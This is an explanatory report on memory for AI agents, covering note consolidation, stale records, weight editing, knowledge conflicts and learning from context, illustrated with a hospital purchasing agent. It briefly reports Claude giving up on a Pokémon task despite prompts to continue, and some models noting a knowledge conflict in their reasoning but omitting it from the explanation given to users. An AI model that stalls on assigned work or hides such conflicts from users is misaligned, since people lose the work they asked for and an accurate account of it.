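Something similar happened in one of the *Pokémon Red* runs. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A one-way ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the road already travelled. Claude used a building near the entrance as a landmark but recorded it as being on the east side. When it next left the building, it noted that it had finished Mt. Moon. A few steps later it fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude concluded that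 it had walked too far west and kept the false belief. It fell back three times in all and wrote that it ought to stop. When the harness prompted it to continue, it retreated to an earlier town, and it never reached the next city.

Even Fable 5 saved a doubtful rule to its memory. After failing seven times to catch one of the easiest creatures in the game, it changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded at once. It then recorded that it should make the same change after three failures. The rule rests on a single success, which may have been luck.

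### Consolidation

To fix bad notes, Anthropic uses a form of consolidation it calls dreaming. Between sessions, a model rereads its notes alongside transcripts of past work, then corrects, merges and reorganises the notes. The idea builds on "sleep-time compute", which researchers at Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, proposed as a way to use a model's idle time to prepare for later questions.

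Anthropic ran this process on the folder that contained the wrong location. Claude compared the note with the transcript, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected folder, Claude walked straight back to Mt. Moon and reached the next city. This is one episode in one game, but the comparison is fair because the only planned difference was the repair. Claude could make the repair because the transcript still existed. At the hospital, consolidation could correct the note about Monday deliveries only if the log included the driver's message about the closed road, because otherwise it would have nothing to check the guess against.

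Consolidation can also build new records. Anthropic tested this on about 350,000 internal files (some 420 million tokens) from Stainless, a software company it had bought, and wrote 25 questions about them. Over 128 sessions, agents running Opus 5 explored the files, wrote linked wiki pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the originals. When the agent answered from the wiki alone, the share of grading criteria it met rose from 13% after two sessions to 48% after 128. With search alone, it met 53%, and with both search and the full wiki, it met 61% and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question.

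Twenty-five questions is a small sample for a difference of eight points, and Anthropic was testing its own models. The trend makes the result more convincing, because search with an early version of the wiki met only 54%. The hospital would have to ask many questions before it saved as many tokens as the 128 building sessions used.

How much a wiki helps depends on the question. On 24 questions about company mergers from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work, the agent scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. More than half of these questions needed facts from several documents. On another task, where a single document usually contained the answer, the wiki did not clearly help. In a third case, Claude wrote a 68-page wiki that was larger than the ten documents it was based on (203 kilobytes compared with 115).

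Several agents writing at once can also damage a store. In a simulated company acquisition, Claude had to write a legal brief from a set of contracts. Several agents building a wiki of the contracts wrote to one shared table of terms, where they overwrote one another's entries, and some terms went missing. The brief that Claude wrote from this wiki covered 41 of the 57 facts the graders looked for, or 72%. Anthropic then had Claude study the failure, revise the instructions and rebuild the wiki. In the new version, a single agent wrote the page for each contract and quoted its terms word for word, and coverage rose.

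### Searching the raw log instead

If the original text is so valuable, an agent might do as well by keeping everything and searching it when a question arises. Kumar reports that his agent matched or beat specialised memory systems by searching its own log, and that dreaming added nothing on strong models. But his company, Hatchery, is a vendor, and the post promotes its own memory design.

Independent tests support much of his case. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 memory systems with plain retrieval over the raw history, using three benchmarks and three models. The memory systems scored lower in 90 of 99 results. The paper defines a memory system's net value as the share of questions that only that system answered correctly, minus the share that only plain retrieval answered correctly. If the hospital's system alone could answer six questions in 100 and plain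 retrieval alone could answer ten, its net value would be minus four points.

Luo (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, found that plain retrieval over raw history ranked first in six of seven settings. Its lead over the best memory system ranged from 0.13 to 5.53 points. When Luo gave the model all the rewritten records, so that no search could fail, the model still did worse than with the raw evidence. Some of the loss therefore happened when the systems wrote their records, and better retrieval could not recover it. Adler and Zehavi (2026), in *Storage Is Not Memory*, make the same argument for a retrieval-centred system of their own.

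Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) report the largest difference in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*. Their agent summarises its context when space runs out but keeps the full history in a searchable text file. On the ContextBench test, it scored 95% to 97%, while methods that discarded text scored at most 21%. On a series of research questions, it beat summarising alone by a smaller margin, 8.8 points. They trained the model separately to use each method, so a frozen model might not search the file as well.

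Most of these tests measure how well an agent recalls something from a long history, which favours a complete log. Zhang also found that a minimal memory matched complex systems on recall, but not on applying remembered rules. In *Agentics*, theahura (2026) gives another reason for caution, reporting no benefit from letting coding agents search their past transcripts when they already had other sources of context. The author's company had built a product around such transcripts, so the finding went against its interests.

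The arguments for raw logs and for consolidation are partly compatible, because the tests that favour logs are mainly evidence against systems that replace the original text with something shorter. Anthropic's wiki did best when the agent could still search the original files, and its repair of the location note depended on the transcript. The hospital should therefore keep the full log, and add notes or wiki pages where orders repeatedly require facts from several documents. It is uncertain how much consolidation would add for the strongest models, since Kumar and Anthropic each tested their own designs.

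A complete log also keeps every statement that has since become false. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which the facts changed after the agent had stored them. An agent that only added records scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

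## What happens when a stored fact changes

The hospital's store lists the supplier of its cheapest antibiotics as licensed. On Monday the head pharmacist replaces that record with one showing that the regulator has withdrawn the licence. She has changed only one record, but several other things should now change too. The agent should cancel the 400 packs it ordered from this supplier last week. The backup on the list of substitutes comes from the same supplier, so the hospital needs a different one. A budget note forecasts a quarterly antibiotics bill of €3,000 using the old supplier's prices, so that figure needs recalculating.

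The new record changes none of these by itself. The agent will cancel the order only if it looks up what it has on order from that supplier. It will spot the problem with the backup only if retrieval puts the list and the licence notice in the same context. The budget note is the easiest to miss because it doesn't mention licences, so a search for them may not return it.

Researchers have found similar leftovers in test stores. *Knowing the Store* (2026) describes software that marked one record of a plan as retracted but left others active because it didn't match "launching" with "launch". In one analysis, all 16 of GPT-4.1 mini's outdated answers and 14 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 19 came from cases with unmarked copies like these. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tested summaries like the budget note, each linked to its source. A newer record had withdrawn one of these sources. The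 models could follow only a few links and often relied on the outdated summary without checking it.

### Why an old record can be worse than no memory

The test Bronsdon cites comes from *TEPA* by Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026). In their simulation, an agent works through 160 tasks and must pick the tool that the environment will accept for each one. It isn't told which tool that is, so records of past successes help. Then the accepted tool changes without notice. During this reversal, the agent with append-only memory, which never removes a record, succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for the agent with no memory.

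The old record still describes the task perfectly, so retrieval keeps returning it and the agent keeps following it. An agent with no memory falls back on its default choices, which are sometimes right. Zhou and colleagues express this as a condition for memory to do more harm than good:

ξ · η > b

Here ξ is the probability that retrieval returns the outdated record, η is the probability that the agent then follows it, and b is the benefit from the records that are still correct. Suppose the agent retrieves the old price list for 80% of antibiotics orders and follows it half the time. That causes 40 wrong orders in 100, so the store is worse than having none unless its other records prevent at least 40 mistakes.

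A fixed program made the choices in this simulation, with no language model involved. The scores therefore show clearly how the failure happens, but they don't measure how often a real agent would fail this way.

### Overwriting, retiring and dating records

The simplest remedy is last-write-wins, which keeps only the newest value for each subject. In the simulation it also scored 21.0%, because it saved only successful actions. The agent followed the old record, failed, and so had nothing new to save.

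Last-write-wins did much better when the new facts were stated outright. Zhou and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash use each store to answer questions from MemoryAgentBench, a test of agent memory. It scored 89.0% with last-write-wins and 58.3% with append-only memory. Overwriting should therefore work for the regulator's notice, but not for a supplier that gradually becomes less reliable without any announcement.

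For changes that nobody announces, Zhou and colleagues count the evidence for and against each record. If s observations have supported a record and f have contradicted it, its estimated chance of being valid is

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The software retires a record when its score falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. A record with ten supporting observations starts at 11/12, or 0.92, and would need 25 contradictions to drop below 0.3. A second rule therefore uses only recent outcomes and retires the record if fewer than 34% of them support it. Retired records move to an archive that ordinary searches skip. With this method, the agent scored 95.0% during the reversal, and most of its errors came in the first few tasks, before enough contradictions had built up.

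The method relies on labels that show which records are about the same subject. When the researchers corrupted 20% of these labels, the score fell to 77.7%. In a separate test with changing user preferences, a version that also tested new records before using them did no better overall than having no memory. The method is therefore good at preventing harm from old records, but the remaining records aren't necessarily useful.

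Archiving a record has an advantage over deleting it, since the supplier may win its appeal. *MoM* (2026) points out that a system cannot recover a record from memory after overwriting it by mistake. Overwriting can also lose information that is still useful. *AMBER* (2026) found that agents with overwriting memory made an average of 1.95 repeat attempts at an action the environment had already rejected, compared with 1.29 for agents that kept everything. *Reglos* (2026), a memory system for personal assistants, marks an old fact as no longer valid but keeps it readable as history. This looks like the best default for the hospital, except where the law requires it to erase something.

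Another remedy is to put a date on every record. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on real-world facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. When the store kept every version, ordinary vector search put an outdated one first for 53% of questions. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first for 92.5%. But the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B, which answered from the results, fell from 55.8% to 32.9%. The model still received the older versions, with nothing to show which was newer.

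A more careful comparison used two stores that returned the same current record first for all 468 questions, but one also returned older versions below it. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly without the older versions and 32.7% with them. For the larger GLM-4.6, the figures were 97.9% and 68.4%. When every record showed its year, Qwen scored 98.3% with either store, and the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank to 1.5 points. Showing the date takes almost no effort, so the hospital should do it in any case. It has to be the date the fact became true, because an old price list uploaded today would otherwise look current.

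Overwriting and retiring also require software to recognise that two records describe the same fact. Murshed made this harder by using short forms of names in later records, as a busy pharmacist might. A system that looked for exact names then put the current fact first for 16.9% of questions, down from 97.2%. When the system matched fragments of names in both new records and questions, the figure was 83.1%.

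Commercial and research systems have failed in other ways. Graphiti, a memory product, correctly marked most outdated facts as invalid, but its default search didn't use the marks. The search ranked the current fact first for 34.7% of questions by default, and for 83.3% when it used the marks. Murshed also rebuilt ERASE, a research method in which a model edits or deletes stored facts as new ones arrive. When run with the smaller Qwen model, ERASE deleted facts about people and organisations that weren't in the new statement.

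### Facts that follow from the changed one

Even if the store contains only the current licence record, the agent still has to work out what follows from it. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests this with chains of two to four facts. If Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson as British prime minister, for example, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. The test includes both invented and real changes.

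The first methods tested write the new fact into the weights. After editing with one of these methods, MEMIT, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J could recall 96% of the invented changes but correctly answered only 7% of the questions that depended on them. Before editing, it had answered 40.5% of the same questions correctly with the original facts. Asking the edited model to reason step by step raised its score only to 11.8%.

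Their alternative, MeLLo, leaves the model frozen and keeps the changed facts in a store. The model splits the question into parts, starting with "Who is the British Prime Minister?" It generates a tentative answer, Boris Johnson, from its weights. The software then retrieves the closest changed fact, that Rishi Sunak is Prime Minister. The model checks whether the two conflict, uses the stored fact and generates the next question, "Who is Rishi Sunak married to?" If the closest stored fact is irrelevant, the model keeps its tentative answer.

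With GPT-J, MeLLo answered 38.9% of the questions about invented changes, compared with 19.9% for the best weight-editing method. Its score fell to 14.2% when the store held the changes for 3,000 questions at once, because retrieval had to find the right facts among many more. The drop was smaller with GPT-3.5, a stronger model, on questions about real changes, where the score fell from 91.1% with one question's changes in the store to 85.5% with all 1,868.

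MeLLo would help the purchasing agent if someone asked whether the backup antibiotic was safe to order. But it works out consequences only when a question is asked, so the budget note would stay wrong. To fix the note, someone, or a consolidation run, would have to search for everything that depends on the old supplier as soon as the licence record changes.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested a wider range of consequences, and checked that other facts stayed the same. In the hospital's case, their six tests would ask roughly the following:

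- Does the agent draw the direct logical conclusion, that the supplier may no longer sell antibiotics?
- Does it combine the change with other facts about the supplier's new status, such as the penalty for buying from an unlicensed company?
- Does it combine the change with facts about something else, such as the backup antibiotic that the supplier makes?
- Does it apply the change when a record uses the supplier's trading name?
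- If the hospital adds a new supplier, does the agent still know about the existing ones?
- Does it leave unrelated facts alone, such as the supplier's address?

The researchers compared editing a model's weights with stating the new fact in the context, in a sentence that began "Imagine that". The context method did best overall. On LLaMA, a seven-billion-parameter model, it beat the editing method ROME by an average of 29 points. On one set of randomly chosen facts, the context method scored 82.5% and ROME scored 48.7%.

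The two methods also failed differently. In a sample of LLaMA's failures, the model declined to answer in 71% of cases with the context method and 45% with ROME. With ROME, it more often gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. For a purchasing agent, answering "unknown" is a much safer mistake than naming an unlicensed supplier. The comparison somewhat favors the context method, because the researchers supplied the right fact every time, so retrieval could not fail.

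### Editing the weights directly

Weight editing aims to change one fact without retraining the whole model. ROME treats a layer of the network as a lookup table. A vector k, the key, represents a subject such as the supplier. Multiplying it by the layer's weight matrix W gives a second vector, which carries what the model knows about that subject. To change the output for key k₁ to a new value v₁, the method replaces W with

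W + (v₁ − W k₁) k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀ k₁)

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) gives this form. Multiplying the new matrix by k₁ gives exactly v₁, but the edit also changes the output for any other key that overlaps with k₁. If k₁ is (1, 0) and another supplier's key is (0.6, 0.8), the second supplier's output shifts by 60% of the correction meant for the first.

MEMIT spreads such changes over several layers so that it can insert thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit tries to prevent side effects by sampling the keys for knowledge that should stay the same and removing any part of the edit that would affect them. In theory, this leaves the outputs for those keys unchanged. But *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains that a finite sample only approximates all the knowledge worth protecting, so each edit still alters some of it slightly, and these changes add up.

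Recent tests found serious damage after many edits in sequence. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) applied up to 1,000 edits and checked the answers under realistic conditions. The edited models gave the new answer 9.3% of the time on average, except with one form of fine-tuning, which reached 40.5%.

AlphaEdit withstands more edits than most methods. Suresh and Hariharan confirmed that it works well for 2,000 edits on the models its inventors used. After 5,000, Llama 3 8B preferred the new answer to the old one only 49% of the time, which is about chance. By 10,000 edits, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had dropped from about 0.6 to 0.1, and it had also become worse at judging which requests to refuse. GPT-J recovered almost completely between 5,000 and 10,000 edits, which nobody has explained, so there is no single safe limit. The method hardly worked on Phi-3 and Gemma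 2, whose layers are built differently.

*Moir* (2026) found that AlphaEdit wiped out Qwen3's maths and coding ability when the sample of knowledge to protect came from the usual Wikipedia text. With a different sample, both abilities stayed close to normal.

Standard checks can miss this damage. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested five combinations of model and editing method. After 1,000 edits, three of them scored no better than chance on MMLU, although the models still reproduced every edited fact.

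Anand also found that editing a model's weights can make it worse at deciding which retrieved documents to believe, even on facts that nobody had edited. After 1,000 edits with a cautious form of fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score was unchanged. But when retrieval returned a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. With MEMIT it fell to 45.4%. Real searches seldom return such an even mix of good and bad documents, so the loss in normal use is probably smaller. Still, it would be risky for the hospital to edit the weights to reduce retrieval.

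### When the record and the weights disagree

Frozen weights can also contradict a new record. If the supplier was well known before the model finished training, the weights may encode that it is licensed, while the new record lists it as unlicensed. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and a frozen model doesn't always answer from the record.

*TokenMem* (Yu, Zheng et al., 2026) measured how often five open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo-3 families followed a passage that contradicted what they had learned. The models followed it in 19% to 33% of cases on altered science questions and in 45% to 61% on altered medical questions. The passages were deliberately false, so the models were sometimes right not to follow them. The researchers had also compressed each passage to 64 tokens, which may have made the models less likely to follow it.

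Their explanation is that the record has to compete for attention. When a model processes text, it divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens. If S_K is the total score of the record's tokens and S_X is the total for the rest, the record's share is

S_K / (S_K + S_X)

If the record scores 2 and the rest scores 8, the record gets 20% of the attention. If the rest rises to 18, the record's share falls to 10%. Yu and colleagues suggest that strong associations in the weights raise S_X, and they propose a trained add-on that processes the record separately. They also expect larger models to follow records less often, but their figures barely support this. On the science questions, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 followed the passage in 20.0% of cases, and the fourteen-billion-parameter version did so in 19.1%.

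In other tests, models followed the context most of the time. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found this for recent models on every dataset but one, although GPT and Claude kept their own answer more often than the others. How a passage is written explains part of the difference between studies. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier experiments. Models kept their own answer 47% of the time when researchers simply swapped one name for another in a passage, but they followed the new claim 96% of the time when it came in a fluent, coherent passage. With 50 to 100 passages in the context, they gave a memorised answer in less than 3.6% of cases.

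A persuasive passage can also be wrong. The same paper reports that GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on questions it could answer from its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when it also received plausible text that contradicted the right answer. A model that always followed its records would act on both the regulator's notice and a supplier's false claim to have won its licence back.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that models were least likely to change their answers to match the context for facts that tend to change or that people dispute. These traits predicted the effect of context better than how well known the fact was. This is a problem for the hospital, because it keeps the store mainly for licences and prices, which change often.

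The pharmacist can make the model more likely to use the notice by including the date, the regulator's name and the reason, instead of writing only "not licensed". She may still not find out when the model ignores it. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Gemini and two open models often noted a conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user. GPT-5.4 pointed out conflicts most often. For something as serious as a licence, the ordering software could check the regulator's list itself and block the order, whatever the model outputs.

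## Whether a fixed network can in principle learn a new concept

The withdrawn licence was a new fact, but it involved concepts the model already had, such as supplier, regulator and licence. A store may also have to supply a concept the model lacks. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades about whether any mind can learn such a concept, and their arguments apply fairly directly to a network whose weights can't change.

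### Three grades of novelty

The easiest case is a new name for something the model already represents. If a manufacturer starts selling paracetamol under the invented brand name "Dolvex", one record linking the two names is enough.

The model has to do more when a new concept combines familiar ones. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) explains fierljeppen, a Dutch sport in which players leap onto a pole in a canal and try to land as far away as they can on the other side. Most readers have never heard of it, but they know about canals, poles and jumping. The hospital might likewise define a "bridge order" as a small order from the reserve supplier when the main delivery is late and stock will run out within three days. Millière and Buckner argue that language models can blend patterns from training into new output, rather than only repeat stored text.

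The hardest case is a new primitive, a concept that no combination of existing ones expresses. For example, a system that can only join statements about named suppliers with "and", "or" and "not" can express that supplier A and supplier B are licensed. To express that every supplier is licensed, including those nobody has named yet, it would need a new basic operation, "every", because any number of "ands" would still cover only the named suppliers.

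### Fodor's argument and Carey's reply

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued from 1975 on that nobody can learn a new primitive concept. On his account, people learn a concept by forming hypotheses and testing them against examples. In a typical experiment, people see which objects count as a "dax" and work out that a dax is anything small or red. To test that hypothesis, they must already be able to think "small or red". Evidence can change how strongly they believe a hypothesis, but it can't give them one they were unable to express. Fodor concluded that learning never increases what a mind can express, much as writing a Python program doesn't expand what Python can compute. He also held that most everyday concepts are primitive, so he had to treat even CARBURETOR as innate.

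The psychologist Susan Carey's reply draws on how children learn numbers. They first recite "one, two, three, four" as a list of meaningless placeholders. They then match the first few words to small sets of objects, notice that each next word goes with one more object, and extend the pattern to the rest of the list. They end up with numbers that their innate representations could not express.

The philosopher Georges Rey objected that the children must already have had the ability to express numbers, and that Carey had shown only how they put it to use. Carey answered that this makes "possessing" a concept an empty idea, because a person would then possess at birth every concept they could ever come to think.

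If Fodor is right, a record can only pick out something the frozen network could already compute. Training would have a similar limit because, as Rule and Piantadosi point out, it also selects from a range of possible weights that the network's design fixed in advance. Fine-tuning has a wider range to choose from.

If Carey is right, a store is a good place for placeholders. Suppose the regulator creates a category of medicines called Class K. The agent first records only that Class K exists and requires a special form. It later adds records of who may sell these medicines, how to store them and which products belong to the class. The name gains meaning with each record, provided the frozen network can combine the records when it reads them.

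Rule and Piantadosi replace the yes-or-no question with a measure:

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

T(c) is the total information needed to specify the concept c, and R(c) is the part that the learner must get from outside. The paper's illustration is a set of word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. One with only a keyboard must get nearly all of that from the typist. One with an unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters needs only their order, which is 57 bits. One with a button for each sentence needs tens of thousands of bits to order them, but it still possesses more than 90% of the text. In the hospital example, records about Class K reduce what the pharmacist has to explain next time, so by this measure the agent as a whole possesses more of the concept, although the network alone possesses no more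 than before.

Naming things also helps a mind with limited working memory. A mind that can combine only five symbols at once can't express a concept that needs six. If it names two groups of three, it can express the same concept with two symbols. A stored procedure with a short name could help a model with a limited context in the same way.

### In-context learning as inference over familiar tasks

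One theory of in-context learning closely resembles Fodor's picture. During training, the model meets many tasks, such as translating or continuing a list. When it reads a context C, it in effect works out which of them it now faces:

p(y | x, C) = Σ_t p(t | C) · p(y | x, t)

Here t is a task from training, x is the new question, and y is a possible answer. If training gave a task zero probability, no context can raise that probability.

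*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives an example with coins. Suppose a network learns to predict tosses of coins whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads in n tosses, its best estimate of the chance of another head is (h + 1) / (n + 2). The network is then given coins that each have either a 20% or an 80% chance of heads (the percentages are invented). After ten heads in a row, the right prediction is almost exactly 80%, but the network predicts 11/12, or about 92%. Extra tosses at the start of the context would shift its predictions, but they can't make it treat the two kinds of coin as the only possibilities.

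Soft prompts, which are vectors that an optimiser adjusts directly instead of choosing words, improved the predictions but did not remove the limit. Weight updates were more flexible. The theory is harder to apply to a large language model because nobody can list all the tasks its training covered.

### Context as a temporary weight change

Another theory describes what the context does inside the network. Most language models are transformers, stacks of blocks in which an attention layer gathers information from other tokens and a feedforward layer then processes the result. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that adding context has the same effect on a block's output as removing the context and changing the feedforward weights W by

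ΔW = (W · δA) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

A(x) is the attention layer's output for token x without the context, and δA is the change in that output when the context is added. This has the same form as the ROME edit in the previous section.

For example, if W is (3, 1) and A(x) is (1, 0) without the context, the output is 3. If the context changes the attention output to (1, 2), the output becomes 5. The formula gives a ΔW of (2, 0), and the changed weights (5, 1) also produce 5 without the context.

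The computer never calculates ΔW, the equivalent weight change, and the real weights stay the same. ΔW differs from token to token and disappears when the context is removed. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every token position, to later blocks and to more realistic layers.

The equivalence doesn't show that context can teach a model everything fine-tuning can. It holds for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training, so it can't by itself explain why trained models learn useful things from examples. The fixed attention layer also determines δA, which limits the weight changes a context can reproduce. Dherin and colleagues showed that the change exactly matches a step of gradient descent, the standard training method, but only for a simplified network with specially chosen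 weights.

### What prompts can and cannot add

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, proved a limit on context within one attention layer. They studied prefixes, optimised vectors that a developer places ahead of the input at every layer. A prefix can do anything a text prompt can, so limits on prefixes also apply to prompts. If token i gives token j a share A_ij of its attention, and a prefix takes a share a_i, the new share is

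A_ij · (1 − a_i)

Suppose a token divides its attention 60% to 40% between two others. A prefix that takes half of the attention leaves them with 30% and 20%, so the ratio is still three to two. The prefix also pushes the layer's output in a fixed direction. This push can select a skill the model already has, but the prefix can't change the relative attention the layer gives to different parts of the input.

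A small one-layer model trained to sort digits in ascending order did so correctly 91% of the time. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but using a prefix instead gave 0% accuracy. In another small model that had already learned both orders and two other tasks, a prefix could select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy.

In these tests, a prefix could also get a 40-layer model to combine skills from its training, but it couldn't teach the model a new one. With a prefix, the model scored 93% on sorting digits and then adding one to each, which combined two training tasks, but only 1% on counting how often each digit occurred. A weight update taught a smaller model the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of adjustable values scored 0%, so a lack of adjustable values doesn't explain the failure.

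It is less clear how far this applies to large models. Petrov and colleagues used mostly toy problems, and they acknowledge that a prefix in one layer can change attention in the next. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed the attention patterns of large models considerably, and longer prefixes changed them more, but the models still performed badly. Petrov and colleagues also predicted that examples in the context could not teach a model to translate a language it had never seen. The next section describes experiments relevant to that prediction. Their theory also implies that records can't give a frozen agent new harmful skills but can bring out any that training left in its weights.

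Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, showed that even a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class, given the right soft prompt. The prompt in effect contains a table of the function's values at sample points, and the attention layer averages the nearby ones. For fairly smooth functions, halving the error takes a prompt about four times as long with two variables and about 32 times as long with eight. The proof is compatible with Petrov and colleagues' result, despite seeming to contradict it, because they had already noted that a soft prompt can match fine-tuning when it holds a lookup table of the answers.

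An agent's store mostly holds ordinary text, which is more restrictive than freely chosen vectors. A vocabulary of ten tokens allows only ten one-token prompts, but there are ten billion ways to assign an answer token to each possible input token. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that text prompts of practical length cannot make a fixed transformer solve every task. Prompts much shorter than the task rarely help, and prompts much longer than the task tend to make the model give the same answer to all questions with the same length and last token. Prompts roughly proportional to the task's length avoid both problems.

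### A fixed model with a notebook

These limits mostly concern a model that reads its context and answers directly. An agent can also write something down, read it later and continue. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) proved that adding this kind of external memory can make a language model computationally universal.

Schuurmans's proof uses a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can run any algorithm if the tape holds the right program. Schuurmans chose one with 15 internal states and two symbols, 0 and 1. For example, if the machine reads a 0 in state A, it writes a 0, moves one place right and enters state B.

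He stored the tape in an external memory and wrote a text prompt for each state. At each step, software fetched the prompt for the current state, inserted the current symbol and sent the result to Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B. The model's output specified what to write, which way to move and which prompt to fetch next. The software saved these values and repeated the cycle. Because the software did only simple text matching and counting, it could not have provided the computational universality.

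Only 29 different prompts could arise. Schuurmans ran them all with the model's randomness switched off, and every output was correct. Since each step matched the Turing machine's, any sequence of steps matched too. The frozen model and its memory could therefore run any algorithm, as long as the memory was large enough.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) later showed that a model can do this without a separate memory if it can generate text without limit.

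An agent can also get around the limits on a single answer by working in repeated steps. For example, a model that could sort only in ascending order could produce a list in descending order by saving the sorted list and then copying it out from the end.

Universality also applies to Fodor's argument. Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are universal in this sense, so they cannot gain expressive power. If concepts are computations, the same is true of a frozen model with an unlimited store. The system that had only "and", "or" and "not" needed "every" as a new primitive, but a universal system can already express it and any other computable concept.

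A system can be universal without being good at learning. Rule 110, a system of eight rules for turning squares black or white, is an example. In Schuurmans's construction, the model only has to follow 29 small instructions correctly. Any new concept would be in the program on the tape, which somebody still has to write.

### Reliability, search and length

Long computations require very reliable steps. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a run of n steps with no error correction succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% per step, a run of 1,000 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. Schuurmans could check every case because there were only 29, while a purchasing agent meets situations that nobody has listed. His model also needed carefully worded prompts, and he couldn't get reliable results from instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something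 else". Some other models failed. Current models are far better at following such instructions, but errors still build up over long tasks.

The agent also has to find the right text. Yu and colleagues proved that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve a huge class of problems that have no known fast method. This result concerns the worst case, and many useful records are easy to write. Still, discovering a rule can take far more work than reading it. A rule that takes 40 bits to specify is one of about a trillion possibilities. The agent can narrow them down by trial and error, but if the pharmacist writes the rule in the memory store, the agent can skip the search.

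The number of steps also matters. Schuurmans's machine handled one binary symbol per step, and each step required running a model with 540 billion weights, so even multiplying two prices would be extremely slow. A practical agent would write ordinary code for the calculation. But it would still need to read its records about Class K before every relevant order, and the more it has to read and combine, the more chances it has to make a mistake.

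Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a frozen model cannot adapt to fundamental changes in its data or its users' needs. They recommend combining a store with occasional weight updates to capture general lessons from it. Given Schuurmans's proof, "cannot" is too strong as a claim about what is computable. The claim is more plausible if it is about efficiency, because with updated weights the agent could avoid working out the same concept again for every order.

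## Experiments on learning new languages and words from context

Translating the Kalamang language tests Petrov and colleagues' prediction that a model can't learn to translate an unseen language from its context. Linguists documented Kalamang only recently, so language models had not learned it in training, but it has a dictionary, a few thousand translated sentences and a 500-page grammar book. In *Machine Translation from One Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues put such material into the context of language models and asked them to translate to and from English. The models reached basic competence, which suggested that a frozen model could learn a language from a book.

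The experiment did not show which part of the book had helped. A grammar book explains rules, such as how to mark the object of a verb, and this one also contains more than a thousand translated example sentences. A model could ignore the rules and reuse words and phrases from the examples.

### Explanations and examples

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose context could hold the whole book, and scored its translations of 100 test sentences with chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects how many words and letter sequences a translation shares with a correct one.

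| Material in the context | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, a word list and 400 more sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The book's examples make up less than a fifth of its text but account for nearly all of its benefit. When translating into Kalamang, the model scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples alone. That lead shrank to 0.7 points when the researchers formatted the examples neatly, with a word-by-word gloss for each sentence.

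The explanations alone still doubled the score for translation into Kalamang, probably because they quote many Kalamang words. Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores from the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the context. Once they accounted for that share, the explanations gave no significant advantage.

Gemini therefore seems to have learned mostly vocabulary, which is the easiest of the three grades of novelty because "sor" is only a new name for a fish. Petrov and colleagues were too pessimistic about the outcome, but their theory may still be correct. Gemini could already have had the skill of translating with a supplied word list, and the context may only have elicited it.

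Neither updating the weights nor putting the material in context was clearly better. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned a small translation model on the book's example sentences, which took an hour on one graphics processor. The model scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book in context, but only 28.6 when translating into English. Gemini scored 6 to 12 points lower when fine-tuned on those sentences than when given them in context.

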